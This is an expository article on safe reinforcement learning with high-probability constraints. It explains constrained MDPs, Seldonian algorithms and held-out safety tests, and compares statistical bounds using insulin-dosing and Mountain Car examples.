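# Safe reinforcement learning with high-probability constraints: training-time methods and held-out safety tests compared

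## What it means for a learned policy to be safe with high probability

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. The program, called the agent, repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, usually written as a probability for each action in each state. Researchers apply the method to robots, medical treatment and fine-tuning language models. In all of these, the policy that collects the most reward can also do damage, during or after training. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep that damage within bounds.

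*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) lists four meanings of "safe" in this field: steady performance under varied conditions, respect for explicit constraints, an objective that matches what people really want, and a way for humans to step in. High-probability guarantees are about explicit constraints. Someone specifies a measurable harm and the largest acceptable amount of it, and the algorithm must find a policy that stays within that limit. The guarantee doesn't cover harms that nobody specified, however high its probability.

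Researchers apply the phrase "with high probability" to at least three different events, sometimes using the same Greek letter, and a system can do very well on one of them and very badly on another.

### Insulin dosing as a decision problem

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high. Too much pushes it dangerously low, a condition called hypoglycemia, and severe cases can triple a patient's five-year mortality. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, use this dosing problem as a test case. The standard dose is

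$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{blood glucose} - \text{target}}{CF} + \frac{\text{meal size}}{CR},$$

where CF and CR are two numbers that a doctor tunes to the patient. Fix those two numbers and you have a policy. Say the reading is 180 mg/dL, the target is 120, and the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate. With CR = 10 and CF = 12.5 the patient injects 10.8 units; with CR = 8.5 and CF = 10, about 13.1. For the simulated patient in Thomas and colleagues' work, the first pair is close to the best available and the second causes frequent hypoglycemia. So a small change in the policy can matter a lot, and the two policies look much alike on paper.

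An episode is one complete run of a policy from start to finish, here one day. The reward falls as blood sugar moves away from a healthy level (6 mmol/L, about 108 mg/dL), and it falls twice as steeply on the low side. The cost is a separate number that measures only the harm. For a reading $x$ below 6 mmol/L, Thomas and colleagues in effect charge $(6-x)^2/5$, so a reading of 3 costs 1.8, and a high reading costs nothing. A cruder cost makes the arithmetic easier: 1 for a day with a dangerous low, 0 for any other day. The average of that cost is simply the fraction of bad days, and the user sets a limit on it, say 0.10. (A real doctor would want a much stricter limit. Ten percent is convenient for the sums.)

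The formal version of all this is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on the earlier history. In the insulin case the state is a full description of the patient's body, of which the policy sees only a blood reading. The expected reward of a policy $\pi$ over an episode of $T$ steps is

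$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$. The expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ has the same form as $J_r(\pi)$, with $c$ in place of $r$, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

A policy that meets the constraint is called feasible. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists variants of the sum: a discounted total, in which later costs count for less, and an average per step.

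Because the constraint applies to an average, the best feasible policy sometimes has to randomize, a classical result of Eitan Altman's that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) recall in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. Suppose a cautious insulin policy gives 4 bad days in 100, and a bolder one gives 20 but controls high blood sugar better. An agent that picks between them at random each morning, choosing the bolder policy with probability 0.375, has an expected cost of exactly 0.10. This meets the limit, even though the patient's risk on days under the bolder policy is 0.20, twice the limit.

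*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways of writing the constraint, including stricter ones that require the cost to stay within its limit at every step with probability 1. The expected-cost version is one of the most popular, partly because cost then has the same mathematical structure as reward, so the same algorithms can handle both.

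In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the transition probabilities. The true cost $J_c(\pi)$ of a given policy is therefore fixed but unknown. An algorithm can only estimate it from data, and the data might be misleading.

### Three events behind one phrase

**The algorithm returns a bad policy.** Let $D$ be the training data and $a(D)$ the policy that algorithm $a$ returns when it gets that data. The guarantee is

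$$\Pr_D\big(J_c(a(D)) > d\big) \le \delta.$$

The failure probability $\delta$ is the largest allowed chance that the algorithm returns an infeasible policy. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm with this kind of guarantee Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. They point out that it makes no sense to ask for the probability that one particular policy is feasible, since it either is or isn't. The randomness is in the dataset, and therefore in the policy the algorithm returns. The algorithm may also return No Solution Found, in which case the doctor's existing settings stay in place.

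The guarantee is easy to misread because its probability covers all runs, including those that find no solution. Suppose the algorithm runs once on each of 1,000 fresh datasets. It finds no solution in 900 runs, returns a feasible policy in 50, and returns an infeasible one in 50. An infeasible policy was returned in 5% of runs, so the algorithm has met $\delta = 0.05$, but half of the policies it returned are infeasible.

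**An episode goes wrong.** For a fixed policy, the guarantee is that a day brings harm with probability at most $\epsilon$, the violation probability. The randomness comes from the patient's meals and metabolism, and from any random choices the policy makes, not from the training data. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) defines safety this way, calling a policy "(1−δ)-safe" if the agent stays inside a safe set of states for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. Requiring the same probability only at each step would be weaker. If each of 24 hourly readings is safe with probability 0.99, the day can still go wrong with probability up to 0.24.

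Their $\delta$ is a violation probability. In similar definitions, Wachi and colleagues write $\xi$ for this probability and Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez write $\epsilon$, while Gu and colleagues use $\eta$ for the probability of satisfying the constraint. It helps to use $\delta$ for the failure probability of an algorithm and $\epsilon$ for the violation probability of a policy, whichever letters a given paper uses.

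**Some policy goes over the limit during training.** An agent that learns by acting runs many policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ before it finishes. Training-time safety requires every one of them to be feasible:

$$\Pr\big(J_c(\pi_n) \le d \ \text{ for every } n\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Wendl, As and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), justify this requirement on the grounds that an agent can be allowed to earn poor reward while it learns, but not to cause harm. Murali and Shankar (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, argue that most existing theory either covers only the policy after convergence or rules out violations only in expectation, and that neither is enough where a single violation can cause damage.

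In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem of this type. Under their assumptions, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy that the algorithm runs, including the one it returns, meets the expected-cost limit. One $\delta$ covers errors in the learned model of the environment, and the other covers an unlucky draw of the finite set of simulated environments. Setting $\delta = 0.05$ therefore guarantees a probability of at least 90% for the whole run.

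### The numbers come apart

Suppose an algorithm with $\delta = 0.05$ and a limit of 10% bad days returns a feasible policy, and 10,000 patients follow it for a day. About 1,000 of them may have a dangerous low without violating the guarantee. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.001 makes it less likely that the policy's true rate of bad days is above 10%, but only a lower limit would reduce the number of dangerous lows that the guarantee allows.

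The reverse case is just as easy to construct. An algorithm could ignore its data and toss a fair coin to choose between a policy with 1% bad days and one with 40%. The first policy gives patients a violation probability of 0.01, a tenth of the limit, but the algorithm picks the unsafe one half the time.

Training can be unsafe even when the final policy's certificate is valid. An algorithm might try 500 settings on real patients, with 200 of those settings over the safety limit, and then check the final policy on fresh data at $\delta = 0.05$. The guarantee covers later patients but not the ones who supplied the data. Checking each policy separately at the same $\delta$ does not help much. If 100 successive policies each have an independent 5% chance of being infeasible, the chance that at least one is infeasible is 99.4%. To keep the summed risk for the whole run at 5%, each policy would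 need a $\delta$ of 0.0005.

The only real dependence among the three is that a training-time guarantee that includes the final policy, as Vignola and colleagues' does, also caps the failure probability for that policy. It doesn't rule out bad episodes. If each of a hundred training days uses a policy exactly at the 10% limit, ten days will be bad on average, and if the days are independent, the chance of at least one bad day is 99.997%. Vignola and colleagues state that theirs is a constraint on expected cost, "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d".

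A user can put a violation probability inside a failure probability. Thomas and colleagues show how in a footnote. Score each episode 0 if it goes wrong and 1 otherwise, and require the average score to be high enough. The result, with $\epsilon$ as the limit, is

$$\Pr_D\Big(\Pr_{\text{episode}}\big(\text{harm} \mid a(D)\big) > \epsilon\Big) \le \delta.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the next patient's probability of harm can be as high as 14.5%. In the worst case, the algorithm returns an infeasible policy 5% of the time and that policy always does harm, while a feasible policy does harm 10% of the time. The total is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.145$. A patient who reads "95% safe" on the label may expect only a 5% chance of harm.

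Some methods limit an overall average of this kind instead. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts how far a new policy may depart from a safe one so that the expected loss, taken over both the calibration data and the next case, stays within a tolerance $\alpha$. Neither this guarantee nor a cap on failure probability implies the other. The worst case above meets its cap of $\delta = 0.05$, but its average of 14.5% exceeds a tolerance of $\alpha = 0.10$. Conversely, suppose a procedure returns a policy with 5% bad days in nine runs out of ten and one with 55% bad days in the remaining run. Its average is 10%, which meets $\alpha = 0.10$, but it returns a policy above the 10% limit in one run out of ten, twice as often as $\delta = 0.05$ allows.

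### Bounding a cost from a sample

To cap the failure probability, an algorithm needs a high-confidence upper bound on the expected cost, not just an estimate of it. This bound is a number $U$, computed from data, that is at least the true expected cost with probability at least $1-\delta$. The policy passes if $U \le d$. An infeasible policy can pass only if $U$ is below the true expected cost, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

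Suppose the data are the costs $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ of $n$ independent episodes of the policy, with mean $\bar Z$. Thomas and colleagues use two formulas. Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$U = \bar Z + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $b$ is the range of the cost, its largest possible value minus its smallest. The formula assumes that the episodes are independent draws from one distribution and that $b$ is known. It needs nothing else, and so it holds for any shape of distribution and any sample size. Student's $t$ gives

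$$U = \bar Z + \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}\, t_{1-\delta,\,n-1},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sample and $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ is the point below which a $t$-distributed variable with $n-1$ degrees of freedom falls with probability $1-\delta$. It also needs independent episodes, and it assumes that their mean follows a normal distribution. For a large sample that is often nearly true, by the central limit theorem, but "nearly" means that the stated $\delta$ is approximate.

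The difference is large in practice. Suppose a policy has 12 bad days in 200, a rate of 6%, and the limit is 10% with $\delta = 0.05$. Hoeffding's bound is 6% + 8.7% = 14.7%, so the policy fails. Student's $t$ bound is 6% + 2.8% = 8.8%, so the policy passes. At the same observed rate, the policy would need 937 days of data, more than two and a half years, to pass under Hoeffding's bound. This is why Thomas and colleagues mostly use the $t$ bound.

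Student's bound can fail, though, when harms are rare and records are short, which is where safety matters most. If a 30-day record contains no bad days, the sample standard deviation is zero, so Student's bound is also zero and the policy passes at any limit. A policy with a true rate of 5% produces such a record 21% of the time, so with a limit of 2%, a test at a nominal $\delta$ of 0.05 would pass this infeasible policy about one time in five. Hoeffding's bound for the same record is 22%, which is correct but too cautious to be useful.

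Both formulas also assume that the policy was chosen without using the test data. An algorithm that uses those data to pick the best-looking of 20 infeasible policies has 20 chances to be misled by luck. If each policy has an independent 5% chance of passing the test, the probability that at least one passes is 64%.

### Learning by acting and learning from records

Which of these guarantees an agent needs depends on how it gets its data. In learning by interaction, also called online learning, the agent runs a policy, sees what happens, updates the policy and runs it again. Its mistakes during training affect real patients, so one can require the algorithm to be safe during training. In learning from logged data, also called batch or offline learning, the algorithm uses existing records, usually produced by a baseline policy, the one already in use. The algorithm harms nobody until someone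 deploys the policy it learns, but collecting the records can itself cause harm. In Thomas and colleagues' simulation, the records came from a range of settings that a doctor had picked, and part of that range caused frequent hypoglycemia.

Importance sampling uses data logged under the baseline policy to estimate what would happen under a new one. It gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would produce more often than the baseline would. The reweighted costs can vary far more than the original ones, which loosens either bound.

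An algorithm that learns by interaction need not guarantee safety during training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) presents one whose guarantee applies to the policy it returns at the end. In the strict version, that policy stays within the cost limit with arbitrarily high probability. A looser version allows a small overshoot of the limit and needs fewer training episodes. The $\epsilon$ in that work is mainly a shortfall in reward, so its meaning differs from other uses of the symbol.

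Five approaches try to deliver guarantees of these kinds. With a held-out safety test, the algorithm chooses one candidate policy using part of the logged data and returns it only if the upper bound on its cost, computed on the rest, is within the limit. Constrained training builds the limit on average cost into the optimization, typically by increasing the weight on cost whenever the current policy exceeds the limit. Chance constraints limit how often an episode goes wrong, and related methods limit conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst outcomes. Safe exploration starts from a policy that stays within the limit in every case the agent considers possible, and tries another only when the data so far show that it will too. Cautious offline learning improves on the baseline using only logged data, and instead of running a separate test, it keeps to the baseline where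 there is little data.

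## Testing a finished policy on held-out data

A held-out safety test can be used with almost any method of producing a policy. The candidate policy can be an insulin formula with two constants or a language model with billions of parameters. The guarantee holds even if its designers trained it on a wrong model of the patient or stopped training too early. In UMass Amherst's tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, the only condition on the search for a candidate is that it doesn't use the data set aside for the test.

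The main argument for this approach is that users can set the limit on harm in terms they understand before seeing any data, as a doctor understands "10% of days". The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward during training, which requires someone to choose the penalty's weight. Thomas and colleagues, in their 2017 preprint, show how hard this is even for a simple regression that predicts job applicants' aptitude. They define harm as the gap between the average prediction errors for two groups of applicants and set the limit at 0.1. The smallest weight that keeps the average gap within the limit is about 4.9. Half that weight leaves the gap well over the limit, and twice that weight makes the predictions worse than they need to be. The value 4.9 has no intuitive meaning, and they could find it only because they had invented the applicants and could generate as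 many as they liked.

Designers can use a penalty to find the candidate policy and then test it, so a badly chosen penalty weight will usually lead to a failed test rather than a harmful policy. In a second tutorial, UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics*, the user only has to label each recorded outcome as harmful or not and set the largest acceptable rate of harmful outcomes. A doctor who can spot a dangerous low in a day's readings can therefore write the constraint without knowing which settings cause dangerous lows.

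All this has a price. The algorithm can't learn from the data it holds back, and it may end with No Solution Found (NSF).

### Constraining the algorithm instead of the policy

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, define the guarantee for any measurable harm. Let $g(\pi)$ be a number that is positive when the policy $\pi$ behaves unacceptably and zero or negative otherwise. An algorithm $a$ is Seldonian if

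$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

which for $g(\pi) = J_c(\pi) - d$ is the same cap on the failure probability as before. NSF counts as acceptable, so $g(\text{NSF}) \le 0$ by convention.

The designer's task is then to solve

$$\max_{a} \; f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $f$ measures how useful the algorithm is and each $g_i$ is one kind of harm. The maximization runs over algorithms, not policies. In practice designers settle for a good algorithm that meets the constraints, since the best one is out of reach. (An algorithm that always returns NSF meets them too. Only its low score on $f$ counts against it.)

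The algorithm cannot simply pick the best feasible policy, because nobody knows which policies are feasible. Thomas and colleagues point out that if it may pick any policy whose upper bound, computed from the data, is within the limit, the chance of returning an infeasible policy can be as large as $\min\{1, \delta|\Theta|\}$, where $|\Theta|$ is the number of policies. Picking the best-looking of 20 policies on the test data causes the same problem. The Seldonian definition avoids it because $a(D)$ is the policy returned after all the searching.

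The limit can be a fixed number, or it can require that the new policy cause no more harm than the one already in use. With a fixed limit, the policy already in use may itself exceed the limit, and it stays in place when the algorithm returns NSF. Suppose the limit is 10% bad days and the doctor's current settings give 12%. If no candidate passes, the patient stays at 12%. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only the policies the algorithm returns.

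### From logged data to a policy or no solution

The simplest Seldonian algorithm randomly splits the data $D$ into two parts. It uses $D_1$, the candidate data, to choose one policy, and $D_2$, the safety data, to test that policy.

Choosing the policy with the highest estimated reward on $D_1$ would usually be a waste of a test, since that policy will often be over the limit. So candidate selection tries to predict the test. For each policy $\pi$ it computes the costs $Z(\pi)$ of the episodes in $D_1$ and solves

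$$\pi_c \in \arg\max_\pi \hat J_r(\pi; D_1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar Z_{D_1}(\pi) + 2\,\frac{\hat\sigma_{D_1}(\pi)}{\sqrt{|D_2|}}\, t_{1-\delta,\,|D_2|-1} \le d.$$

The mean and standard deviation come from $D_1$, but the sample size is that of $D_2$, because the candidate will be tested on $D_2$. UMass Amherst calls the factor of 2 a hack. Without it, the search tends to settle on policies that look safe on $D_1$ by luck and then fail the test. Suppose there are 100 days of candidate data and 400 days of safety data, and a policy has 7 bad days in the candidate data. The predicted bound is 9.1% without the doubling and 11.2% with it, so a 10% limit would exclude the policy only with the doubling.

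Overfitting can be much cruder than this. In UMass Amherst's *Example*, a later open-source version of the insulin problem, the algorithm searched for the best range of settings within the one a physician had proposed. It kept shrinking its range until only a few of the recorded days fell inside. Penalizing small ranges didn't fully solve the problem, so the developers fixed the range's area at a third of the original. Overfitting of this kind makes the algorithm less useful, but it doesn't break the guarantee, because a candidate that looked good on $D_1$ by chance has no such advantage on $D_2$.

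In the safety test, the algorithm returns the candidate if the upper bound $U(\pi_c, D_2)$ on its cost is within the limit, and NSF otherwise. It does not then test the second-best candidate on the same data. UMass Amherst notes that a rerun after NSF needs entirely new safety data.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof takes a few lines. For any fixed policy $\pi$, the definition of a high-confidence upper bound says that

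$$\Pr_{D_2}\big(U(\pi, D_2) < J_c(\pi)\big) \le \delta.$$

The algorithm returns an infeasible policy only if $U(\pi_c, D_2) \le d < J_c(\pi_c)$, which means that the bound for $\pi_c$ was too low. Now hold $D_1$ fixed. The candidate depends only on $D_1$ (plus any random numbers used in the search, which we can count as part of $D_1$), so $\pi_c$ is now a fixed policy too. And since $D_2$ is independent of $D_1$, fixing $D_1$ doesn't change the distribution of $D_2$. The inequality above therefore applies to $\pi_c$:

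$$\Pr\big(\text{infeasible policy returned} \mid D_1\big) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } D_1.$$

Averaging over $D_1$ gives the same bound without the condition, which completes the proof.

The guarantee does not depend on how many policies the search considered, so searching through a million policies on $D_1$ requires no adjustment to $\delta$. This is why the method suits neural networks.

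Independence is needed at only one step, where fixing $D_1$ must not change the distribution of $D_2$. It is easy to lose. Tuning the learning rate by looking at test results makes the candidate depend on $D_2$, and so does dropping "outlier" days from the records after seeing which candidate they hurt. A less obvious problem arises when the dataset contains many days from each of a few patients. If a random split puts the same patients in both parts, a candidate that suits those patients will look safe in both, even if it is unsafe for other patients.

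The simplest way to break the test's guarantee is to test two policies on the same data and return one that passes. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use this case to explain why they split the data. If both policies are infeasible, each can pass by mistake with probability $\delta$, and the algorithm errs whenever either does. The probability of error can therefore reach $2\delta$, which happens when the two mistakes never occur together. For example, one policy might be dangerous on days with large meals and the other on days with small ones. A sample with unusually few large meals makes the first policy look safe and the second look worse than it is, and a sample with unusually many does the reverse. If each kind of misleading sample occurs 5% of the time, the algorithm returns a dangerous policy 10% of the time.

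When an algorithm tests one policy for several harms, the tests' error probabilities do not add up. Suppose the candidate must pass three tests on the same data, each at $\delta = 0.05$. If the candidate violates any of the three limits, the algorithm can return it only if the test for that limit misses the violation, which has probability at most 5%. The other two tests can only lower the chance that the algorithm returns the candidate, so the overall bound stays at 5% rather than rising to 15%. Extra constraints therefore make NSF more common without raising the bound on the failure probability.

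### An example with 400 held-out episodes

Suppose a clinic has fixed its candidate settings and has 400 held-out days on which patients used exactly those settings. The patient had a dangerous low on 24 of these days, an observed rate of 6%. The limit is 10% and $\delta = 0.05$.

Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$U = 0.06 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{800}} = 0.06 + 0.061 = 0.121,$$

and the algorithm returns NSF. Student's $t$ gives

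$$U = 0.06 + \frac{0.2378}{\sqrt{400}} \times 1.649 = 0.06 + 0.020 = 0.080,$$

and the algorithm returns the candidate.

A third option is the exact binomial bound, which works only when each day's cost is either 0 or 1, as it is here. It assumes only that the days are independent and share the same rate of bad days, so it needs no normal approximation. The upper bound is the true rate at which the chance of seeing 24 or fewer bad days in 400 falls to 5%. That rate is 0.083, so the candidate passes again.

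The three bounds differ in how many bad days they allow. A policy with a true rate just above 10% should fail, so it can be used to compare the bounds' actual error rates.

| Bound | Value for 24 bad days | Most bad days that still pass | Chance that the 10% policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.121 | 15 | about 2 in a million |
| Exact binomial | 0.083 | 29 | 3.6% |
| Student's $t$ | 0.080 | 31 | 7.5% |

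When the user sets a failure probability of 5%, the actual probability with Hoeffding's inequality is thousands of times smaller, so the test rejects many good policies. With the $t$ bound, the failure probability exceeds 5%, even with 400 episodes. The exact bound is the better choice when the harm is a yes-or-no event and the data come from the candidate policy itself.

### Estimating the cost of a policy nobody has run

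The data usually come from the baseline policy $\pi_b$ rather than the candidate, since the test is meant to make running the candidate unnecessary. This problem hardly arises in supervised learning, where one can apply a new predictor to old data and count its errors. A new insulin policy, though, would have led to different injections and different blood sugar.

Importance sampling gets around this by reweighting. For a recorded episode $\tau$ with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, the weight is

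$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and the estimated cost of $\pi$ from $n$ episodes is

$$\hat J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\, C(\tau_i),$$

where $C(\tau)$ is the total cost of the episode. To see why this works, write out the probability of an episode under either policy. It is the probability of the starting state, times the probability of each action, times the probability of each transition. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy, so everything else cancels in the ratio. The estimate is correct on average, and nobody needs to know how the patient's body responds to insulin. One does need to know the probabilities with which the baseline chose its actions, and the baseline must sometimes take every action that the candidate would take.

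The weights can vary so widely that the estimate becomes unreliable. Suppose the baseline picks between two doses with equal probability, and the candidate picks the higher one 60% of the time. Each decision multiplies the weight by 1.2 if the higher dose was given and by 0.8 if the lower one was. After 100 decisions, an episode with 50 of each has a weight of 0.13. The average weight is still 1, because a few rare episodes have enormous weights, up to 83 million. The average squared weight is $1.04^{100}$, or about 50, and after 200 decisions it is about 2,500, even though the candidate barely differs from the baseline. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) warns that the variance of importance sampling easily grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

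Hoeffding's inequality is useless in this situation, since its $b$ would be 83 million. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, found a way to compute a usable bound. They bound the reward from below, and the method depends on that direction. Let $X_i \ge 0$ be the weighted reward of episode $i$, and cut off every value above some constant $c$, so that $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$. The cut can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the average of the $Y_i$ is also a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is

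$$L = \bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2\,s_Y^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $s_Y^2$ is the sample variance of the $Y_i$. A small $c$ throws away real reward and a large $c$ inflates the last term. The algorithm chooses $c$ on a twentieth of the data and computes the bound on the rest, which is the held-out idea again on a smaller scale.

Most samples contain none of the rare, heavily weighted episodes, so the estimated average is usually too low. That error is cautious for reward but dangerous for a cost limit. Cutting off large values lowers the estimate further. The estimate also leaves out any harm from actions that the baseline never takes, because those actions are missing from the records. One solution is to score each episode by its safety, $1 - C(\tau)$ for a cost between 0 and 1, find a lower bound $L$ on the weighted average of that score, and use $U = 1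 - L$ as the upper bound on the cost.

That caution can make the test much harder to pass. In the clinic example, suppose now that each of the 400 held-out days used settings drawn at random from a wide range, and that the candidate draws only from one quarter of that range. Days inside that quarter get a weight of 4 and the others get 0. If 100 days fall inside and 6 of them are bad, the estimate is $4 \times 6/400$, again 6%. But the $t$ bound is now 0.1001, so the candidate, which passed easily before, narrowly fails. Hoeffding's bound is 0.305. If the algorithm instead bounds the safety score from below, the $t$ method gives an upper bound of 0.20 on the rate of bad days.

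For such cases, Thomas and colleagues use a variant that drops the days outside the candidate's range, which here means averaging over the 100 days inside it. The $t$ bound is then 0.0996, so the candidate passes, but the exact binomial bound on the same 100 days is 0.115, so it fails. Both calculations are reasonable, so their disagreement suggests that there isn't enough data.

A model of the environment can reduce the variance without becoming something that the guarantee depends on. Jiang and Li's doubly robust estimator works backward through the episode. At each step it computes

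$$\hat V_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\big(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the ratio of action probabilities at that step, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $\hat V(s_t)$ and $\hat Q(s_t, a_t)$ are a fitted model's predictions of the reward still to come, before and after the choice of action. The weights now multiply only the model's errors. A good model makes those errors small. A bad model gives up the advantage, but the estimate is still correct on average, provided that the model and the candidate policy come from other data.

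Jiang and Li tried this on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With ordinary importance sampling, the agent could not accept policies very different from the baseline. It improved much faster with the new estimator. When they deliberately used bad candidates, the new estimator was at least as safe as the old one at 5,000 episodes and the same level of caution. However, their agent chose the best-scoring policy from 40 combinations of data split and policy mixture, so the confidence level of a single test doesn't apply to its choices.

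### High Confidence Policy Improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* combines these parts into a complete algorithm. The user sets a minimum expected reward and $\delta$. The algorithm puts one fifth of the episodes into the candidate data and four fifths into the safety data. It then searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to pass the safety test. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted lower bound. The search estimates reward with weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights. This estimate is slightly biased but varies much less than the ordinary version, and the bias doesn't affect the guarantee because the guarantee doesn't depend on the search.

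For the test, Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to compute the lower bound. One is the concentration inequality with the cutoff $c$. Another is Student's $t$. The third is a bootstrap, which draws 2,000 new samples from the data with replacement, looks at how much their averages vary, and corrects for skew. Only the first makes no false assumptions, so they call an algorithm that uses it safe and the other two semi-safe. (In the later papers the word for an algorithm that relies on reasonable but false assumptions is quasi-Seldonian.)

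They checked the three bounds on a gamma distribution, whose long upper tail resembles that of weighted rewards. For samples of 20 to 2,000 values, they computed a 95% lower bound on the mean 100,000 times and counted how often it was above the true mean. The concentration inequality's bound was never too high. The $t$ bound was too high less than 5% of the time on small samples and approached 5% on large ones, while the bootstrap bound stayed near 5% throughout. These results support using the $t$ bound for rewards, but not as an upper bound on costs with the same long tail, where small samples push the error rate above 5%, as the 7.5% in the clinic example illustrates.

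On Mountain Car, as expected, the bootstrap needed the least data to improve on the initial policy and the concentration inequality needed the most. With 50 episodes, the concentration inequality never led to a policy change. With 900, it produced safe improvements, and with 5,000, all three methods reached an optimal policy.

Thomas and colleagues got the 900 down to 400 with a better search. When data are scarce, the search overfits and proposes policies that fail the test. They therefore restricted it to mixtures

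$$\mu_\alpha(a \mid s) = \alpha\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy and $\alpha$ limits how far the candidate can move away from it. If $\pi_0$ takes an action 40% of the time and $\alpha = 0.5$, the mixture takes it between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm picks $\alpha$ by cross-validation: it splits the candidate data into up to 20 parts, and repeatedly optimizes on all but one of them and checks the result on the one left out. The bound and the test stayed exactly as they were, so more than half of the data requirement came from poor candidates and not from the strictness of the test.

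The experiments also measured how often the algorithm accepted a policy worse than the minimum when the whole procedure was repeated as new episodes came in. This happened in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car, with 5% allowed, and never on a small grid world or an advertising problem built from a large company's data. These runs reused safety data from one round to the next, which the proof for a single test doesn't cover, so the low error rates are encouraging but don't test the theorem.

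The choice of bound matters even more outside reinforcement learning. In the job-applicant example, Thomas and colleagues needed around 500,000 applicants before the Hoeffding version returned a solution more than half the time, and around 1,500 with the $t$ bound. Both versions kept their errors below $\delta$. The 2019 paper also includes a test on real records from 43,303 Brazilian students, where the task was to predict from entrance exams whether a student would have a grade average above 3.0. They used five definitions of fairness and ran 250 trials. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five definitions, while two existing methods designed for fairness each violated at least one.

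### The diabetes simulation

The best-known demonstration in reinforcement learning is the insulin experiment, which doesn't use a held-out test. The doctor proposes a range for the two settings, CR from 8.5 to 11 and CF from 10 to 15, and each day the patient uses a pair drawn at random from it. The algorithm tests 27 smaller ranges, fixed in advance and each a quarter of the size, all on the same data. To account for this, it computes 28 bounds, one for each smaller range and one for the doctor's own, each at $\delta/28$ instead of $\delta$. The chance that any of these bounds is wrong is then at most $\delta$, so the algorithm can pick any range that passes.

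At $\delta = 0.05$ and with large samples, this makes each margin of error about 77% wider than a single test on all the data would. Holding out four fifths of the data for one test would make it only 12% wider, but would leave little data for the search. With 180 days of records, the remaining fifth is 36 days, and only about 9 of those would fall in any one of the smaller ranges. A search based on 9 days per candidate would be close to guesswork, so testing every candidate is reasonable when the list is short and there is little data. For a neural network, with its millions of possible policies, splitting is the practical option.

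In the experiment, the new range must not cause more low blood sugar than the doctor's range, with $\delta = 0.05$. The comparison algorithm uses the same data and 27 ranges but has no constraint. It returns the range with the highest estimated reward, which already includes a penalty for low readings. Thomas and colleagues ran both algorithms 200 times on datasets of different sizes, using a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials.

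The unconstrained algorithm often returned ranges that made low blood sugar more common, while the Seldonian algorithm never did. The Seldonian algorithm sometimes found an improvement with one month of data and almost always did with six. In the *Science* version, Thomas and colleagues report safe improvements with one to five months of data. In the 2017 results, the unconstrained algorithm was safe at least 95% of the time from about 75 days of data onward, and the Seldonian algorithm began to return solutions regularly at 100 to 150 days. The guarantee therefore added a wait of roughly 25 to 75 days, although the patient would not have known at day 75 that the unconstrained algorithm had become safe.

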